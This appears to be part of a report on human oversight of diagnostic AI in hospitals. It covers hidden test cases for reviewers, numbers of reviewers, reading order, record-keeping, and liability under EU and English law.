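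Hidden test cases need strict technical controls so that no test report reaches a real patient's record or triggers a recall letter, and no test case delays an urgent scan. The hospital should also never falsify the AI output for a current patient to see whether the doctor notices, because the patient would be harmed if the doctor missed the error.

Staff should know in advance that the programme exists, what it measures and who will see the results, but not which cases are tests. The hospital should coach reviewers who score low, and change their duties if coaching fails. If it uses the scores mainly for discipline, reviewers may protect themselves by ordering extra scans for every doubtful patient, which would improve their scores but make care worse. The person who selects the test cases should have no stake in the AI product, since a manufacturer or the manager who bought it might prefer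 errors that are easy to catch.

*Augmentation or erosion?* proposes audits of unaided competence as a safety indicator but warns that they still need prospective validation. This test needs the same validation. A good score makes it more likely that a reviewer will catch errors in ordinary work, but a hospital should compare scores with what later happens to patients before relying on them.

### When the system is more accurate than its overseer

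Some systems will make fewer mistakes than the best available reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that such a system may improve its users' performance only slightly when they cannot tell which advice to accept. If a radiologist is right less often than the software, letting her overrule it may seem pointless.

Suppose the only question is whether disease is present, the software is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, and the reviewer alone would be right for 800. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 230 patients. The reviewer is right in 40 of these cases and the software in 190. If her opinion always prevails, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%.

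But she does not have to overrule the software every time she disagrees with it. Suppose she does so for only 30 patients, those where her reasons are strongest, and is right about 20 of them. She corrects 20 errors and introduces 10, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. A less accurate overseer can therefore improve the results of a more accurate system if she is right in more than half the cases where she overrules it.

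This is most likely when she knows something that the software does not, such as the patient's symptoms or an earlier operation. A vague feeling that the image looks different is a weaker reason. A hospital could ask reviewers to record what information led them to overrule the software, and then check which reasons turned out to be good.

Other parts of oversight do not require the overseer to diagnose better than the software. A radiographer can notice that the software has analysed the wrong patient's scan, or an image too blurred to use. A data specialist can discover that the software misses more cancers than it did last year by comparing its results with patients' later diagnoses, which were not available to the software or the radiologist at the time. A manager can suspend the software without knowing how to read scans.

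Even when an AI system's result is correct, the clinician must decide how to act on it, and equally accurate predictions can lead to different decisions. In an example from Tambone and colleagues, an AI system predicts that a child with a complex heart condition is likely to have a harmful reaction to their medicine. If an equally good alternative exists, the doctor may change the medicine. If the child's heart depends on it and the alternatives are dangerous, the doctor may reasonably continue it and monitor the child closely.

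Even with these tasks, a reviewer who has no extra information will often have no way of catching a plausible mistake that the software makes on a good image. Giving her more authority or another course on AI will not change that. The hospital can send such cases to a more specialised reader or arrange a different test, such as a biopsy. If the inserted-error test shows that a reviewer's changes do more harm than good, the hospital should reassign her or limit the cases she reviews, because her signature would otherwise suggest more protection than patients have.

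## Deciding how many reviewers a case needs and running the review

Once a hospital has tested its reviewers and knows roughly how many AI errors they catch, it has to decide which outputs one reviewer can check alone. The manufacturer's instructions or national law may set a minimum number of reviewers. Above that minimum, the AI Act requires only that oversight match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), adds in its guide to the Act that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding the other checks and governance must be.

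### Five questions about each output

The number of reviewers is easiest to set by type of output rather than by patient, before the software goes into use. "Normal" and "abnormal" results from the same product need separate decisions. A false alarm on a mammogram leads to further tests that usually expose the mistake within weeks, but a false all-clear may stay hidden until the woman finds a lump.

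| Question | One reviewer may be enough | More reviewers may be needed |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm would a wrong output do? | An unnecessary blood test | Death or a major operation |
| Can doctors reverse the harm? | They can stop a short course of tablets | They cannot replace an organ they have removed |
| How soon would the error surface? | At a follow-up visit next week | When symptoms appear in two years |
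| How often does the AI fail on such cases? | Rarely, according to local figures | Often, or nobody has measured it |
| How long can the patient wait? | Minutes | Days |

The first four answers determine how much checking an output needs. The last mostly determines when the checking happens, because a second reviewer can still look at the case after treatment has started.

A rough calculation helps with the cases in between. Suppose one reviewer working with the AI still gets 2 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and a second reviewer would correct half of those errors without adding new ones. At three minutes a case, the second reviewer spends 50 hours to correct one error. If the first reviewer gets 40 of every 1,000 wrong, the second corrects 20 errors in the same time, or one every two and a half hours. Spending 50 hours to correct one error may be justified when it means finding a curable cancer,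 but not when it means finding a sprain.

If the AI fails often on one group of patients, the hospital should consider switching it off for that group before adding reviewers, because extra reviewers are expensive.

### Matching reviewers to patients

**One reviewer** can be enough when a follow-up visit gives a second chance to catch a missed injury. Suppose a woman falls on her hand and the software finds no fracture on the X-ray. The emergency doctor checks the X-ray, examines the wrist, splints it if it is tender and arranges a follow-up visit. If the doctor and the software have both missed a small crack, the wrist will still hurt at that visit, and a second X-ray can show the crack.

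**Two independent reviewers.** If the software grades a man's prostate biopsy as a cancer that needs surgery, two pathologists should each grade the slides without seeing the AI's grade or each other's. Removing the prostate is irreversible and can leave him incontinent or impotent, and the cancer may turn out to be milder than the software's grade. Surgery can wait a few days, so there is time for both reviews.

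**Some cases need a team.** A breathless woman has a CT scan that shows scarring in both lungs, and the software suggests idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive disease with no known cause. An allergy to pet birds or a reaction to a medicine can look similar but needs different treatment. The radiologist can interpret the pattern on the scan, but a second radiologist looking at the same scan would not know about her contact with birds or her blood tests. A lung physician has asked about the birds, and a rheumatologist may be needed to interpret the blood tests.

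**Some urgent cases need one reviewer now and another later.** A man arrives at night with sudden weakness on one side. A clot-dissolving drug could save part of his brain, but less of it with every minute of delay, and the drug could kill him if the stroke is a bleed. Neither the radiologist nor the software finds bleeding on the CT scan. Waiting half an hour for a second radiologist would probably do more harm than good, so the doctors should treat him based on the first reading and have a colleague check the scan as soon as possible.

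The decision is harder if the software reports a bleed that the radiologist cannot see. She should immediately recheck the marked area and phone a colleague while the team prepares the drug. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) suggests automatically escalating such conflicts to human review in high-stakes fields, including emergency care. In a stroke, that rule would need a time limit, after which the treating doctor decides with the information available.

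### The argument over a fixed two-expert rule

A hospital could give every case two experts instead of sorting cases first. Sorting relies on somebody predicting where the AI will fail, and some failures will surprise everyone. A fixed rule also covers cases where the AI and the first reviewer make the same mistake, and a manager cannot quietly relax it in a busy winter. The EU's legislators chose a two-person rule for biometric identification, and Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues recommend blinded double reading in breast screening.

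The biopsy simulation by Elmore and colleagues gives the rule some support, since second opinions on every case reduced disagreement with the reference diagnosis by 6.6 percentage points. But limiting second opinions to cases where the pathologist wanted one or the laboratory's policy required it achieved most of that benefit, a reduction of 5.5 points.

The rule's most obvious drawback is that it takes up specialists' time. A radiologist who rereads straightforward scans has less time for patients still waiting for a first report. Waiting for the second expert would also harm some patients, like the man with the stroke. The second expert also adds little after seeing the same misleading AI output as the first.

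Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, objects more broadly that policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms cause (Green, 2022). He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get democratic approval for its justification. Gaube and colleagues are similarly concerned that making overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means of doing so creates an illusion of control.

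Green was not writing about medicine, and his objection is weaker in breast screening, where second readers have been shown to find additional cancers. It is much stronger against a hospital that introduces a two-expert rule because the rule sounds safe. Such a hospital could provide the evidence he demands by measuring how many of the first reviewer's errors the second one corrects, and could submit the results to a committee that includes patients.

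The evidence favours a fixed rule for named categories of diagnosis rather than for every AI-assisted diagnosis. These are categories in which an error would do serious, lasting harm and the patient can wait, such as a cancer diagnosis that leads directly to major surgery.

### Whether the clinician commits before seeing the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Wilson, Fisher and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of working in radiology. Some participants saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional answer before seeing them.

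Those who committed first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. Committing first seems to weaken the AI's influence without helping people tell good advice from bad. This helps in a department where readers tend to follow the software's mistakes, as in the mammography experiments. It could do harm where clinicians already ignore good advice, as many did in Nairobi.

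In the experiment, participants who had committed first were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A hospital that asks its readers to commit first should therefore send disagreements to a second reviewer automatically.

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, told the managed care journal AJMC (2026) that a better order of work could probably improve radiologists' performance, but he wants more research on which order is best. The EDITH breast-screening trial should help, because it includes both orders.

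Until those results arrive, it is sensible by default to have readers record their opinion of an image before seeing the software's, when there is time. This is partly because the hospital needs that first opinion to find out where the two disagreed before the software could influence the reader.

Suppose a radiologist reports a shadow, then withdraws the finding after seeing that the AI classified the film as normal. Her final report agrees with the AI, but the patient may have cancer. The hospital should therefore compare the AI's output with her first opinion and send this film to a second reviewer. If the AI instead marks an area she had overlooked and she accepts the mark, a second review is less urgent because the patient will usually have further tests anyway.

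Clinicians can also influence a language model. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), the clinician's assessment could push the model towards good or bad advice. One prompt in the paper instructs the model to ask, before it analyses a case, whether the clinician wants to share their reasoning. If the clinician declines, the model ranks the possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and only then invites the clinician's view for a joint summary.

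A hospital that wants two separate opinions should make this second route the default. If a doctor types "probably pneumonia" and the model agrees, their agreement is poor evidence that the patient has pneumonia.

### What the second reviewer sees and who decides

The second reviewer should have the images, the request form and any earlier scans, but not the first reader's conclusion or the AI output. She should also not know why she was given the case. If her list contains only disputed cases, she will know that someone suspects a problem with each one, so the hospital should include some cases on which the first reader and the AI agreed.

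Once she has recorded her opinion, the system can show her everything. This matters because a blinded reviewer may overlook a small lesion that the software has marked correctly. She should examine the marked area before she agrees with the first reader that nothing is there.

If the second reader still disagrees with the first, the two should discuss the case and share anything the other may not know. If they cannot agree, a third clinician decides. Past accuracy on disputed cases is a better reason to choose this arbitrator than seniority, which hospitals often go by. The arbitrator should not be the first reader's line manager, whose view would be hard to oppose later, or the person who pushed for buying the software.

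Berz considers several ways to settle a disagreement between a doctor and an AI. A second algorithm would be fast and consistent but could neglect the patient's circumstances. A second doctor can consider those circumstances but would take longer and be somewhat subjective. Berz would not ask patients to decide between two authorities they cannot assess. But if the disagreement leaves a real choice, such as a biopsy now or another scan in three months, the doctor can explain both views and decide with the patient.

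She also suggests standing panels with members from medicine, data science, law and ethics. Such panels would be too slow for most individual patients but more useful when the same disagreement recurs, for example if radiologists repeatedly reject the software's marks on scans from one machine.

### A year of scans in one department

Suppose a department reads 20,000 scans a year, and the first reader and the AI disagree on 8% of them. A second reviewer reads those 1,600 scans and a random 2% of the 18,400 on which they agreed, or 368 more. At three minutes each, the 1,968 second readings take about 98 hours. A second reading of all 20,000 scans would take 1,000 hours.

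The saving depends on the assumptions:

| Second readings | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Discordant scans and 2% of the rest | 1,968 | 98 |
| Discordant scans and 10% of the rest | 3,440 | 172 |
| Discordant scans at 15 minutes each, and 2% of the rest at three minutes | 1,968 | 418 |
| The first reader and the AI disagree on 36% of scans instead of 8%; 2% of the rest | 7,456 | 373 |

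Disputed cases are often hard, so 15 minutes each may be more realistic than three. The last row uses roughly the disagreement rate that Storey and colleagues found between radiologists' reports and chest X-ray software that flagged most films. At 15 minutes each, reviewing those disagreements would take about 1,800 hours, far more than double reading everything. A department should therefore measure its own disagreement rate in a silent trial before promising any savings.

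The larger danger is that the first reader may already have adopted the AI's mistake. Suppose 600 of the 20,000 patients have the disease, and the AI misses 90 of them. If the first reader records a diagnosis before seeing the AI output and finds 70% of those 90, the reader and the AI disagree on 63 scans, which go to the second reviewer. Both miss the other 27. If the reader sees the AI output first and finds only 40%, which is close to what Taib and colleagues measured, only 36 scans go to the second reviewer, and 54 patients are wrongly told they don't have the disease.

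The second arrangement is worse for patients but looks more efficient, because there are fewer disagreements to resolve and the review takes less time.

The random sample will find few of these patients. A 2% sample contains on average about one of the 54, whom the second reviewer may also miss, and has roughly a one in three chance of containing none. If the second reviewer finds no errors in the 368 sampled scans, the agreed scans could still contain up to about 150 errors at 95% confidence, even assuming the reviewer recognises every error. Finding none in a 10% sample would lower that limit to about 30, but reviewing the larger sample takes another 74 hours.

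The small sample can still reveal a serious failure. If an update caused the reader and the AI to both be wrong on 2% of the scans they agreed on, the sample should contain about seven of these errors over a year. The department can pool several years to estimate a lower error rate, as long as the software and working methods stay the same. If it adds high-risk patients to the sample, as in the American smear rules, it must analyse them separately because their error rate will not be typical.

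### Warning signs

A review can run on schedule for months without catching anything. A hospital can notice this early from three figures if it knows roughly what to expect from each.

The hospital should track each radiologist's override rate, the share of the software's flags that she rejects. Suppose experts re-read a sample of the flags and find that 15% are false. A radiologist who checks 200 flags should then reject about 30. If she rejects two, she is probably passing on false alarms. The hospital should also count how often she reports disease that the software did not flag. A radiologist who rejects many false flags but never adds a finding may have stopped searching the unflagged films.

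It is suspicious when a radiologist signs off a few seconds after opening a scan, especially if they have not scrolled through all the images. Skilled radiologists can be quick, so it is fairer to compare each person with their own earlier times. Rushed reading may also be due to the work schedule rather than the radiologist. Green made this point about the people who review automated account bans at Gmail, who have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

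**Disagreement by the second reviewer.** Suppose blinded second reviewers side with the AI against the first reader in one out of ten cases where the two disagree. The chance that such a reviewer would support the first reader in 50 of these cases in a row is about 0.5%. A run like that suggests that the reviewer can see the first opinion or is guessing it from the wording of the request.

If one of these figures looks wrong, the hospital can test whether reviewers still catch AI errors by giving them cases with known errors. If the figure changed in the same week as a software update, the hospital should check the software before blaming the staff.

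### What to keep on record

Besides each reviewer's first opinion and what they could see at the time, the hospital should save any later changes and the final decision, with a short reason. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, say the system's own log should hold the software version, the inputs and outputs, the times, what users did, any overrides and any adverse events. The version is easy to forget, but nobody can later reproduce what the radiologist saw without it.

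The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping automatic logs is much too short for this purpose. A cancer missed at screening may surface two or three years later, and the patient may take longer still to bring a claim. Keeping the review record for as long as the rest of the patient's file would be safer.

Missing records can also weaken a hospital's defence. Berz explains that English courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In one case, a ferry company had not made legally required noise measurements, and the court looked more favourably on the evidence of the employee suing it. Berz expects similar reasoning to apply to AI, so that a hospital cannot benefit from the obscurity of a system whose outputs it chose not to save.

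Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite a European study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations. Once the high-risk duties apply, fines for breaching them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Who answers when reviewers differ

One named clinician should issue the final report and answer for it, even when two or three people have contributed. Otherwise each reviewer may assume that another has made the decision. The other reviewers remain responsible for their own readings, and the hospital is responsible for the rota, the software and the rules of the review.

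According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the American physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that accountability is the clinician's lasting role as AI improves. They consider it real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, a second reviewer who signs off without thinking about the case adds no accountability.

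A disagreement between reviewers does not prove that one of them was negligent. Under English law, the test is whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI, but argues that they may have to justify departing from its advice if the system is lawfully in use, gives intelligible reasons and has been endorsed by an institution such as NICE, which issues guidance for the NHS. A doctor could give a reason specific to the patient or point to a known weakness of the software, but unease alone would not be enough. A doctor could also be negligent for following an output that contradicts the patient's symptoms.

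Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible when AI causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

Courts have decided few such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two scenarios, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The error was the same in every version, but the AI's role differed:

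| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| The AI also found no bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Agreeing with the AI therefore protected the radiologist somewhat, while disagreeing with it made the same mistake look much worse. In some American hospitals the software's findings stay permanently in the image archive, so a lawyer could easily show a jury the mark that the radiologist rejected. The other rejected marks, most of which may have been false alarms, would not be part of the case. A hospital that knows its software's local error rates can at least show them to the jury. According to Bernstein, people are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts AI once they know that the AI makes mistakes.

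The order of reading matters to jurors too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding (AJMC, 2026). Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he had read it both before and after the AI's result.

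This gives radiologists a legal reason to commit to a reading before they see the AI's, but it does not show that doing so makes patients safer, because the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. The study covered only a case in which the AI was right, so it does not show how jurors would treat a radiologist who had followed the AI's mistake.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, worries that radiologists will avoid disagreeing with AI because a wrong disagreement can count against them in court. Patients would then face unnecessary scans and anxiety, and everyone would share the cost. A second reviewer could reduce this pressure. A radiologist who believes an AI flag is false would have a colleague's separate opinion on record, so she would not have to choose between ordering a pointless test and taking the whole risk herself.

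The penalty for rejecting AI extends beyond American juries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and added German participants. Because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, the researchers also recruited German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended chemotherapy dose, and rated the doctor's decision from 1 (not reasonable) to 7.

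When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American laypeople gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. The German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, all the groups gave similar ratings to doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it.

The scenario concerned treatment, so it may not predict judgements about a missed diagnosis. In the standard-dose version, the doctor who rejected the AI also departed from normal practice, which may explain part of the penalty. That doctor's average rating was still above the middle of the scale. A reviewer who overrules the software for a good reason and records it has less to fear than the stroke experiments alone suggest.

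### When the patient sues the manufacturer

A patient in the EU may also be able to claim against the company that made the software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause, even if no one was careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that products already on the market by then stay under the old rules, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new ones. Member states also have to write the directive into national law. Only Hungary had done so by June 2026, and Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, so a hospital needs to check the law in its own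 country.

Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a patient by arguing that a human reviewer should have caught the error. If defective software misses a tumour and the radiologist also overlooks it, the radiologist's omission does not lower the manufacturer's liability to the patient, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

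The patient must still show that the software was defective, and a single missed tumour may not be enough, since no diagnostic software finds every tumour. The court has to consider the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. A manufacturer could argue that its software was safe enough when two radiologists read every scan. That argument would put a hospital that used only one radiologist in a difficult position.

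If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume a defect, though the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. The hospital's records may matter just as much, because they can show whether the software failed, the radiologist rejected a correct result, or both.

A hospital can also count as a manufacturer under the directive, for example if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. The directive does not affect ordinary negligence claims, so patients can still sue the hospital or, where national law allows, the clinician.

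Patients generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The outer limit is normally ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Britain has no equivalent rule for software yet. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed one. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish a final report in late 2027.
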